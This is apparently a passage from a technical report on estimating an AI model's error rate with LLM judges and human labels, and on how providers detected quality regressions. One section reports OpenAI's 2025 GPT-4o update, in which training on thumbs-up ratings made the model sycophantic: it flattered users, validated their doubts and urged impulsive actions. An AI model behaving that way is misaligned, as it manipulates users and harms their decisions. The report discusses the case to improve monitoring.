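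The retailer has to estimate both rates from graded answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an interval that accounts for the uncertainty in those estimates. The paper estimates accuracy instead of the error rate. In its terms, specificity is the catch rate, 80%, and sensitivity is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, which is 1 minus the false alarm rate, or 95%. With 92% of answers accepted, the formula gives (0.92 + 0.80 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.80 − 1), an accuracy of 96%.

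Let e be the error rate, p the flag rate, c the catch rate and f the false alarm rate. If the judge has checked n answers, and reviewers have graded r correct answers and w wrong ones, the variance of the estimate is about

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − e)² × f(1 − f)/r + e² × c(1 − c)/w] / (c − f)².

A random sample of 400 answers contains about 384 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. The three terms in the square brackets are then 0.0000015, 0.000114 and 0.000016. Dividing their sum by 0.75² gives 0.000234, and 1.96 times the square root of that is 3.0 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false alarm rate. Running the judge on another million answers would barely reduce it, because the first term is already tiny.

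To compute the final interval, Lee and colleagues shift its centre slightly and add one flagged and one unflagged answer to each graded group, which makes the interval more reliable for small samples. Suppose this week's 400 labels include 20 wrong answers, and the judge flagged 16 of those and 20 of the 380 correct ones. The corrected estimate is 3.7%, with an interval from 0.4% to 6.8%. The Wilson interval for the labels alone is 3.3% to 7.6%, which is about a third narrower.

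The correction can do more harm than good when there are few labels. Lee and colleagues ranked six chatbots by how often people preferred their answers, using judges' verdicts with and without the correction. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the uncorrected ranking was never completely right in 100 random splits of the data, and the corrected one was right in 37. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the uncorrected ranking was right in 86 splits and the corrected one in 46. Raising the labelled share of the data from 10% to 40% made the correction helpful again, with the corrected ranking right in 75 splits and the uncorrected one in 61.

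### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference skips the catch rate and the false alarm rate. The retailer takes the judge's average over all outputs and subtracts the average error the judge made on the labelled sample:

1. The judge flagged 8% of the week's 50,000 answers.
2. Among the 400 graded answers, it flagged 36, or 9%, while reviewers marked 20, or 5%, as wrong. It was therefore 4 points too high on average.
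3. The estimate is 8% − 4%, or 4%.

With a random sample, this estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, but a judge as inaccurate as the retailer's makes it less precise than using the labels alone. False alarms make up 4.8% of the judge's verdicts and missed errors 0.8%, so the difference between verdict and label has a variance of 0.048 + 0.008 − 0.04², or 0.0544. The labels have a variance of 0.04 × 0.96, or 0.0384. The margin of error is therefore 2.3 points, compared with 1.9 using the labels alone.

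*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with a tuned version that multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight. A weight of 0 removes that contribution, and a weight of 1 gives the plain method. The best weight for the retailer is about 0.39. For yes-or-no verdicts and large samples, the tuned version is equivalent to a simpler calculation called post-stratification, which uses the verdict only to sort the labels into groups.

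In the retailer's sample, 16 of the 36 flagged answers were wrong (44.4%), as were 4 of the 364 that passed (1.1%). The labels alone gave an error rate of 5%, partly because chance had put too many flagged answers into the sample. Across the whole week, 8% of answers were flagged and 92% passed. Post-stratification corrects the imbalance by weighting the two groups by those shares, which gives 0.08 × 44.4% + 0.92 × 1.1%, or 4.6%.

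### Four uses of the same 400 labels

| Use of the labels | Estimate from this sample | Margin at the retailer | Margin with 50% errors and a better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the judge | 5.0% | 1.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.7% | 3.0 points | 2.4 points |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 4.0% | 2.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Post-stratification | 4.6% | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |

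The margins in the third column use the retailer's true rates. The post-stratification margin depends only on the variation within each group. The weighted average of the within-group variances is 0.08 × 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.92 × 0.0087 × 0.9913 = 0.0271, so the margin is 1.96 × √(0.0271/400), or 1.6 points. A proportionally stratified sample has the same margin, although here the retailer forms the groups after drawing the sample.

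Rogan–Gladen does worst at the retailer because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity. The reviewers found that 20 of 400 randomly chosen answers were wrong. This is direct evidence about the error rate, but the formula doesn't use it.

The order of the methods changes with the error rate and the judge's accuracy. The last column is for an assistant that gets half its answers wrong and a judge that catches 95% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct answers. Human labels alone are least precise in this case, because yes-or-no results vary most when both outcomes are equally likely. Every method that uses the judge roughly halves the margin of error.

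Chen and colleagues prove that, with large samples, the tuned method is at least as precise as the plain one, which is at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen. In large samples the tuned method is also at least as precise as labels alone, since it can choose a weight of 0. In small samples it has to estimate the weight, which makes it less precise. In their test on real human preferences, with 41 to 49 labels, the 90% intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide for the tuned method, 0.35 to 0.44 for the plain one and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. The simple formula for the labels alone gives a width of about 0.23 to 0.26, so the judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, seem to have added no precision. Using the judges' raw averages was still worse, because in several comparisons their intervals never contained the true value.

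### When the labels come from somewhere else

Unlike the other two methods, Rogan–Gladen works even if wrong answers are more common in the labelled sample than in live traffic, as long as the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate are the same in both. Suppose the retailer saves reviewers' time by using an archive of 200 wrong answers and 200 correct ones. The judge flags 160 of the wrong answers and 10 of the correct ones, so its catch rate and false alarm rate are still 80% and 5%, and Rogan–Gladen still gives 4%. Plain prediction-powered inference gives 15.5%, because the judge flagged 170 of the 400 archived answers when 200 were wrong, and the method adds that 7.5-point difference to the live flag rate of 8%. Post-stratification gives 23.5%, because it assumes that wrong answers make up the same share of flagged answers, and of passed answers, in live traffic as in the archive.

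Lee and colleagues show this in simulations where the live error rate is 50% and the error rate in the labelled data varies from 25% to 75%. Only Rogan–Gladen remains unbiased throughout. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar result from comparing Rogan–Gladen with a method that converts a judge's numerical score into an expected human grade. That method needed far fewer labels than Rogan–Gladen when the labelled data matched the live data. When they didn't match, its bias reached 14 percentage points, while Rogan–Gladen's stayed below 0.7.

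The retailer could therefore pool labels from many weeks to estimate the judge's two rates, then apply them to this week's flags. With 6,400 labels from 16 weeks of random samples, the margin for this week falls to about 0.8 points, even if nobody has graded any of this week's answers. Pooling the labels without the judge would give only an average over the 16 weeks.

This works only if the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate are the same on live answers as on the labelled ones, though the proportion of wrong answers can differ. If the archive's wrong answers are mostly planted price errors, which are easy to catch, the retailer might measure a catch rate of 95% and calculate an error rate of 3.3% instead of 4%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the catch and false alarm rates could vary with answer length, style or the type of question, and suggest estimating them separately for groups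 such as short and long answers.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Kim calculates how many human reviews are needed when an automated judge rates every item and people rate a random sample. The judge's ratings supplement the human ratings rather than replace them. Because the investigator sets each item's chance of human review, the estimate stays valid even if the judge predicts human ratings poorly.

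The calculation starts with n*, the number of reviews that would be needed without a judge. Let N be the number of items the judge rates and ρ² the squared correlation between the human ratings and the values predicted from the judge. The required number of human reviews is then

n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N).

In Kim's example, a study would need 200 human reviews without the judge, and ρ² is 0.7. If the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 human reviews are enough. If it rates only 400, 100 are enough. However many items the judge rates, the number of human reviews can't fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here.

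For the retailer, ρ² is only 0.29, although the judge's verdict is correct for 94.4% of answers. A judge that passed every answer would be correct for 96% and have a ρ² of zero. Using the judge's verdicts, the retailer needs about 283 human labels, 29% fewer than the 400 it would need for the same precision without them.

Kim also shows that reviewers should concentrate on the kinds of item where the judge predicts human ratings poorly. If ρ² is 0.8 for half the items and 0.3 for the rest, a study can match 200 ordinary reviews with 33 from the first half and 61 from the second, or 94 in total, whereas another valid split needs 195. In Kim's examples, though, the best split saved at most 12.9% compared with using one sampling rate for all items, and often about 2%.

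ρ² has to be estimated from a pilot study, and the estimate may be wrong. If the retailer's pilot suggested 0.5 when the true value was 0.29, the retailer would plan about 200 reviews and get the precision of 283 reviews without automated judgements, instead of the intended 400. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value of ρ².

Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested the savings on real model outputs in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. They used 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. This let them hide the answers, reveal a few as if people had checked them, and compare the estimate with the true value. In the main simulation, they estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy, which was 80.54%. They grouped the model's answers by its stated confidence and repeated each audit 5,000 times.

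| How the audit divides 200 labels | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Equally among the confidence groups | 4.56 points |
| In proportion to group size | 2.46 points |
| By Neyman allocation, using the true variation in each group | 2.41 points |

A simple random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Equal division is much worse because GPT-5.5 rarely reports low confidence, so most of the labels go to small groups. Proportional division is almost as good as the ideal division and doesn't require knowing the groups' error rates. Grouping by confidence is useful even though several models were strongly overconfident, because answers with higher confidence were still usually more accurate.

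In the same study, Choi and colleagues tested whether an LLM judge could reduce the number of human labels needed. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, which gave 56 pairs and 413,562 verdicts. The researchers compared the labels needed for a Rogan–Gladen estimate with those needed for a plain random audit of equal precision. The judge saved labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test whose questions include images, it saved none.

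Agreement with human labels was again a poor guide to how many labels a judge would save. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it would have taken four times as many human labels as a plain audit. The best pair was GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. The judge was right 89% of the time and cut the labels needed by about 31%. On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 accepted 40.2% of wrong answers, which Choi and colleagues call its false-positive rate, so its catch rate as defined in this report was 59.8%.

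With the cost of running the judge included, the six favourable pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold that ranged from $0.09 to $21.55, depending on the pair. At three minutes per label and $20 an hour, a label costs the retailer $1, so four of the six would save money. This overstates the savings, because it leaves out the cost of finding enough correct and wrong answers to calibrate the judge. But the study covers only multiple-choice questions, which the judge must solve itself, and checking an answer against a returns policy may be easier.

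Lee and colleagues found a similar result on human preferences between chatbots. On one benchmark, none of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, made the Rogan–Gladen estimate more precise than human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark. By their formula, even a judge that catches 95% of errors and has a 5% false alarm rate helps only if the error rate is between about 6% and 94%. At the retailer's 4% error rate, a judge that catches 80% of errors would need a false alarm rate below about 1.8% to help.

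Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the error rate together with the judge's catch rate and false-alarm rate, but restrict the judge's rates to a range that the human labels make plausible. This stops a few unrepresentative labels from producing an implausible catch rate. The method cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that don't group answers. A version that grouped answers by the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. The method introduces some bias if the judge's true rates lie outside the range.

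Most of the disagreement comes from the method. Choi et al. and Lee et al. compare Rogan–Gladen with using labels alone, and with most judges it is no better. By Choi et al.'s measure, the retailer would need more than twice as many labels with its judge as without it. But with post-stratification or Kim's design, the same judge reduces the number of labels needed by 29%, because those methods retain the information that the labels provide directly.

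Some automated judges don't help much even then. Martinon and colleagues applied the tuned form of prediction-powered inference to the investment fund's assistant and got almost the same estimates and intervals as from human labels alone. Agreement between the judge and the human graders was sometimes close to chance. The retailer can check whether its own judge would help by calculating ρ² from labels it already has.

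### Certifying that the error rate is below a limit

Sometimes the retailer needs a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the error rate is below the 6.5% that a contract allows. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) designed a test for this in *Noisy but Valid*. The test has at most about a 5% chance of approving a system whose true error rate is at or above the limit.

The test first converts the 6.5% error limit into a flag rate of 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.065, or 9.9%. It then subtracts a safety margin of 1.645 times the standard error, which accounts for uncertainty in the flag rate, the catch rate and the false alarm rate. With 400 random labels, the margin is 2.0 points, so the flag rate must be below 7.8%. The retailer's assistant fails because its flag rate is 8%.

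The assistant would have passed a test based on the human labels alone. With 16 wrong answers in 400, its measured error rate is 4%, below the direct test's limit of about 4.5%. If the retailer knew the judge's two rates exactly, the limit on the flag rate would be 9.7% and the assistant would pass easily. Feng and colleagues call this difference the oracle gap, and the usual way to narrow it is to collect more labels for calibration.

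In experiments by Feng and colleagues on toxic comments and unsafe answers, the test beat human labels alone when the judge had a high catch rate and few false alarms. Versions of prediction-powered inference usually did better still. The team defends its method as a way to see what is wrong with a judge, since it reports the catch rate and the false alarm rate separately. They also warn against using the same labels to choose the best of several judges and then to calibrate it. The chosen judge will have scored well partly by luck, so its measured rates will look too good.

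### Errors that judges share

None of these corrections identifies which wrong answers a judge misses. For example, the corrected average can be right even if the judge passes every wrong answer about sale items.

Judges miss some errors because they lack the information needed to detect them. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that received only an answer found no error in three separate runs, but it flagged the answer when it also received the three source passages. Giving the retailer's judge the current returns policy and the customer's order may therefore help more than buying a stronger model.

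Automated judges often make the same mistakes, so adding more of them helps less than it would if their errors were independent, and even a unanimous verdict is not a substitute for a human label. If two judges each missed 20% of the retailer's 2,000 wrong answers a week, 80 would get past both if their errors were independent, but 400 would if they missed the same ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine carried about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such case would be expected from independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of one model built specifically for making decisions.

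A judge can also share errors with the system it grades. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) tested judges on questions with known answers. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models. If the retailer replaces the model behind its assistant, the same judge's catch rate may change, so the old calibration no longer applies.

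### Recalibrating when the judge or the system changes

A small change in the judge can be mistaken for a large change in the assistant's error rate. If an update raises the judge's false alarm rate from 5% to 6%, the flag rate rises to about 9%. If the retailer still uses the old rates in the Rogan–Gladen correction, it gets an error rate of 5.3%, which includes 640 extra wrong answers that don't exist.

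A new version of a model may grade more strictly or more leniently than the last. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in models that grade essays and found that strictness shifted by different amounts and in different directions. Agreement with human graders improved slightly from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, then fell by a larger amount from 4.5 to 4.6.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. They distinguish three kinds of change:

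| What changes | How it looks | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The starting point of the scale | All scores move up or down but keep their order | Recalibrate |
| The order | Some answers that used to score higher now score lower | Score the old answers again with the new judge |
| The resolution | Nearly all answers get the same score | Don't use the new judge |

Qwen 3.6 was mainly a case of the first kind, as it was more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 was a case of the third. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score but still wrote a different, relevant justification for each. Someone reading only the justifications would probably not have noticed. On code reviews, the same version still separated good work from bad, so a judge's record on one task doesn't guarantee its performance on another.

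Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 calls to a new judge on already graded examples before relying on its scores. The retailer can do this with its archive at almost no cost, since people have already graded those answers. The archive needs plenty of wrong answers, because a random sample of 400 answers contains only about 16 wrong ones, and the judge's catch rate (the share of wrong answers it flags) can then be measured only to within 20 points either way. With 200 wrong answers, the margin is about 5.5 points. The wrong answers have to include some that the judge passed, because if reviewers collect them only from answers the judge flagged, its catch rate will appear to be 100%.

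A rented judge may change without notice, so Li repeats this kind of check continuously. The retailer would keep a fixed set of human-graded answers, called anchors, and regularly send one to the current judge, mixed in with live traffic. Because the anchors and their grades never change, a lasting shift in the gap between the judge's verdicts and the human grades must come from the judge. One sequential test monitors the anchors and another monitors the live scores. If only the live test signals, the system has probably changed. If the anchor test signals first, or within a set period after the live test, Li's rule attributes the change to the judge, because a changed judge makes the live alarm unreliable.

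In tests on chatbot answers, the method detected an unannounced switch of judge version in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system. When Li gave the judge a stricter prompt, which also set off the live test, the rule correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. It was right in all 240 runs on summaries, where the prompt had a larger effect. The retailer has to test the anchors often, because if the live test signals much earlier than the anchor test, the rule will wrongly attribute the change to the assistant.

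Anchors can't detect when an unchanged judge becomes less accurate because the answers have changed. *PromptOps* (2026) counts this as judge drift, which it defines as a fixed judge agreeing less with the intended human standard as the cases change. In its experiments, revising the judge's prompt could restore the lost performance, but the paper warns that a revision may fix known failures while breaking cases the judge used to handle well. The retailer should therefore recheck old cases as well as new ones after each revision.

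For example, after the new returns policy described earlier, the error rate doubled to 8% and the catch rate fell to 42.5%, but the flag rate stayed at 8%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is therefore still 4% if it uses the judge's old rates. The anchors all predate the policy, so the judge grades them as before and they trigger no alert. Detecting the change requires new human labels. If reviewers labelled a fresh random sample of 400, they would find errors in about 42.5% of the flagged answers and 5% of the passed ones, and post-stratification would put the error rate at about 8%, with a margin of 2.5 points.

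## Degradations that providers detected late

The companies that build language models have far more data and staff for measurement than a retailer, yet some of their changes have made their products worse without their tests detecting it. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of several cases, which establish the dates and most of the causes. Any claim that a particular check would have caught a fault sooner is a judgement made with hindsight, because the companies rarely reported how much worse the answers became.

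### The GPT-4o update that users liked in tests

OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but OpenAI doesn't say how many of them got sycophantic answers.

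The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that training uses to make some responses more likely than others. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares the results, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the evaluations and A/B test, despite the testers' doubts.

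A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. The update had trained the model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's A/B tests use the same kind of rating among other measures. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, both the training and the test favour flattery.

A fixed set of prompts could have caught the change if it had included people describing bad plans or mistaken beliefs. If the share of sycophantic replies had doubled from 10% to 20%, about 200 prompts for each version, or 20 hours of grading, would have given an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Nobody had made sycophancy one of the failures to count before a release. That was probably the obstacle, rather than sample size, although the real increase is unknown.

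It is fair to criticize OpenAI for omitting this test, because it already knew about the risk and its testers had noticed a change in tone. The omission is easier to see in hindsight, though, since in early April this was one of many tests OpenAI could have written.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality stop a release, even when A/B results look good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce even subtle updates.

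### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

A model can also get worse when nobody has retrained it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the software and servers that run its Claude models:

| Fault | Began | Models | Anthropic's fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
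| A wrong setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should be very unlikely | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spreads requests among its servers made the fault much more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted.

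The 30% is much higher than the 0.8% because one person sends many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of being affected. The messages weren't actually independent, because once a conversation had reached a wrong server, its later messages usually went there too. As a result, some people had many more messages misrouted than others. Among customers who reached the same model through Google's cloud service, less than 0.0004% of requests were misrouted.

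Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. This caution had some basis, since the programmer Willison remarked in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* that complaints about declining models often turn out to be unfounded. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's change to the servers.

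Anthropic was already running benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and it released changes to small groups first. It says its evaluations were too noisy and missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark that scores only the final result hides such mistakes, just as a retry hides a failed first attempt. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, making the faults harder to reproduce.

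The wrong setting was the easiest of the three to detect automatically, because it sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which a simple rule can flag. Even if only one answer in 10,000 had contained them, a rule that checked every answer would probably have found a case within days at the retailer's volume, and much sooner at a provider with millions of users. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. The fault also caused syntax errors in code, which a character rule would miss.

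Human review would have been a poor way to find the routing fault early. Anthropic doesn't say how often misrouted requests got wrong answers, so suppose half did, against a normal error rate of 4%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall error rate would rise to only 4.4%, and detecting that rise would take about 46,000 reviews each from before and after the change. If 16% of requests had been misrouted for long enough to sample, about 200 reviews from each period would have sufficed.

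Knowing which server had produced each answer would have helped far more than a larger sample. On the same assumptions, 20 answers from the wrong servers and 20 from the right ones would usually have shown the difference. Better still, a rule could have checked whether the length of each request matched the type of server that received it, without anyone judging the answers. But someone would have had to think of logging the server type and expect it to affect quality.

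The compiler bug was the hardest to reproduce. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on how many requests the server was processing together and whether debugging tools were on. A fixed prompt set could have caught it only by running repeatedly on the live servers under normal load. Anthropic had found a related fault in December 2024 and worked around it. When it removed the workaround in August 2025, believing it had fixed the cause, it exposed a deeper bug.

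Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that more reliably distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also promised better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening users' privacy.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Six months later, Claude Code got worse again, for reasons that had nothing to do with the servers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

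| Change | Released | Ended | What Anthropic's tests had shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude reasoned less by default | 4 March | 7 April | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits |
| The software deleted old reasoning when a user returned after more than an hour, and a bug made it keep deleting on every later turn | 26 March | 10 April | No problem in code reviews or several kinds of software test |
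| The system prompt limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in its final reply | 16 April | 20 April | No decline in several weeks of testing |

The changes affected different people at different times, so they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use of Claude Code reproduced the problems. The API was unaffected, so a check that Anthropic was still running the same model would have found no change, even though Claude Code users' complaints were justified.

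Anthropic had measured a small loss of quality from the new default reasoning setting and accepted it in exchange for speed, so better detection wouldn't have prevented the mistake. Users disagreed with that tradeoff, though most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible. Larger samples can't determine how much quality users would give up for a faster answer, so providers have to ask them.

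The deletion bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive because it could no longer see why it had taken its earlier steps. Single questions would never have triggered the bug. Testers would have had to start a task, wait more than an hour and then continue for several turns. Even then they might have missed it, because two unrelated experiments hid the bug when Anthropic tried to reproduce it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause.

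Cost records might have given an earlier clue. The bug repeatedly forced the servers to process text they could have reused from temporary storage, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits unexpectedly fast. A daily chart of how much text the servers reused, with a separate line for sessions resumed after a break, might have shown a drop soon after 26 March. One of the unrelated changes would have made the drop smaller, because it suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic doesn't say in its account whether it kept such a chart.

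Anthropic found the evidence about the word limits during its investigation, when it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic picked this result out of several, which tends to exaggerate an effect, but chance is a less likely explanation when the drop appears in two models.

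A small prompt set could easily miss a drop of that size. If the 3% drop is in percentage points, and 10% of tasks change from right to wrong or from wrong to right between versions, a paired comparison needs about 870 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it, well above the retailer's 500 prompts. The comparison also has to use tasks on which shorter answers lower performance, and Anthropic's evaluations before release apparently didn't.

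Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. Changes that might reduce quality will reach users gradually, after a waiting period. More employees will use the public version. Anthropic gave two models the faulty code to review, along with the other code needed to understand it. Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug and Opus 4.6 didn't, so a review by the newer model might have stopped the bug before release.

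### A habit that grew over several releases

Some changes are too gradual to detect by comparing consecutive weeks. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included in the check. OpenAI found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%.

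OpenAI wasn't alarmed by its models' habit of mentioning goblins until GPT-5.4, when the habit became much more noticeable. It then broke the figures down by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in all other responses. This led OpenAI to a reward signal that had favoured creature metaphors. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the signal from training, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and had the habit too.

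Live monitoring suits this kind of drift, but someone has to know which words to count. Suppose "goblin" normally appeared in five of the retailer's 50,000 weekly answers and a new model raised that to 14. Chance alone would produce 14 or more in about one week in 1,400. That looks convincing if someone had already chosen to watch the word, but a retailer tracking thousands of words would see several such jumps every week by chance. A monthly total of 55 instead of 20 would stand out even among thousands of words.

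### Faults that operators found for themselves

The retailer rents its model, so it can't inspect the provider's servers or training. The Executive Brief's *Claude 4.5 folded post_body into description, breaking JSON contracts and reports* summarises the experience of a team in the same position. Its system turned employees' questions into structured requests to a reporting service. The team had moved from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 3.7 and then 4.0 without trouble, but after it moved to 4.5, the model began putting the contents of one field into another, and users got wrongly filtered reports. The summary gives no error rate beyond "a meaningful percentage of requests".

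A schema check that required the missing field to be non-empty would have caught this on the first affected request. If the field could legitimately be empty, the check would have passed the faulty requests, but a chart of how often it was empty would probably have shown a jump on the day of the upgrade.

*Regression*, an operator's post, reports that GPT-5.5 wrote its opening reply twice in a row in about 12% of new conversations. Later replies were rarely doubled. The operator confirmed the problem from its bills and by running the same prompt 30 times in each of several configurations. Normal openings used about 77 to 93 tokens, while doubled ones used about 130 to 258. At that rate of doubling, a random sample of 30 openings from live traffic would include at least one doubled reply about 98% of the time. A test that examined only the middle of conversations would have missed nearly all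 of them.

Operators can sometimes detect a model substitution without reading any answers. In *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch* (2026), a ChatGPT user posted the record of a 23 August 2026 request for GPT-5.6 that had gone to GPT-5.5-mini. A single user's post can't show how common this was or why it happened. But if the service returns the model's name with each answer, the retailer can compare it with the name it requested, which takes almost no effort.

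### Why published failures are a selected set

Providers choose which failures to explain. Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026), a copy of an OpenAI status notice, records that GPT-5.5 was "performing worse for some users" on 15 May 2026 and had recovered within two days. The notice doesn't give the cause or the number of users affected. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) records about ten and a half hours of incomplete or malformed answers in August 2026. Such notices are too brief to show which measurements detected the fault and which missed it.

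Faults that a test catches before release rarely get public attention. Suppose a provider makes 100 harmful changes in a year, its tests stop 97 of them, and users discover the other three. If the provider publishes only those three, every published case will be one that its tests missed. Readers therefore can't judge from published cases how well a provider's monitoring performs, or whether OpenAI's is better than Anthropic's. Published cases also exclude faults that neither tests nor users noticed.

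These accounts also do not show that complaints reliably indicate degradation, because providers seldom write postmortems about complaints that lead nowhere. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an investigation of complaints about its programming assistant, is a partial exception. Users had reported that tasks were taking much longer, but OpenAI found no general slowdown, and response times had improved. It did find that the model sometimes retried tasks with longer and longer time limits, and that its constrained decoding had a subtle bug.

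## Setting thresholds, responding to alarms and keeping records

A warning is little use unless someone has decided beforehand how to respond. OpenAI, for example, released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts. Operators have similar trouble. At workshops that Rao and colleagues held for NIST, one participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected", and others asked who was responsible for fixing it.

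### When an action is worth its cost

Let A be the loss an action causes, L the loss it would prevent if the fault is real, and p the chance that the fault is real. The action is worth taking when p × L is greater than A, so the threshold is p = A/L.

Suppose a wrong answer costs the retailer $5 on average. If the error rate rises from 4% to 5%, the 500 extra wrong answers cost $2,500 a week, or $10,000 if the fault lasts four weeks. An investigation that costs $1,000 is worth starting if the chance of a real fault is above 10%. If going back to last month's version would cost $6,000 in lost improvements, it is worth doing only if that chance is above 60%.

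The precision of the measurement limits how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose the retailer acts whenever reviewers find 20 or more wrong answers in a random 400. This happens in about 18% of weeks when the true error rate is 4%, and in 53% of weeks when it is 5%. If one week in 20 is bad, with a 5% rate, and the rest are at 4%, only 13% of these alarms are real. That is just enough to justify an investigation, but not a rollback. Raising the cutoff to 24 makes 24% of the alarms real, but the retailer then misses about four bad weeks in five. It needs more evidence to justify a rollback, which is more expensive than an investigation.

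Some failures can't sensibly be given a monetary cost. Abbas and colleagues add up the expected cost of failures such as mistaken refunds, but they leave severe failures out of the sum and set a fixed limit on their probability. Savings therefore can't offset a risk of severe failure above that limit. It is hard to verify that a system stays within the limit, though. To show with 95% confidence that severe failures occur less than once in 50,000 answers, reviewers would have to read about 150,000 random answers and find no severe failures.

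### Limits on the error rate and limits on change

The retailer needs a limit on the assistant's error rate, such as the 6.5% in the retailer's contract, and a limit on how far that rate may move from its baseline, such as one percentage point. Without the second limit, a rise from 2% to 4% would raise no alarm, even though whatever caused it may still be getting worse. The first is needed because an assistant that has been wrong 7% of the time since launch hasn't moved from its baseline.

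It also has to decide which figure to compare with them:
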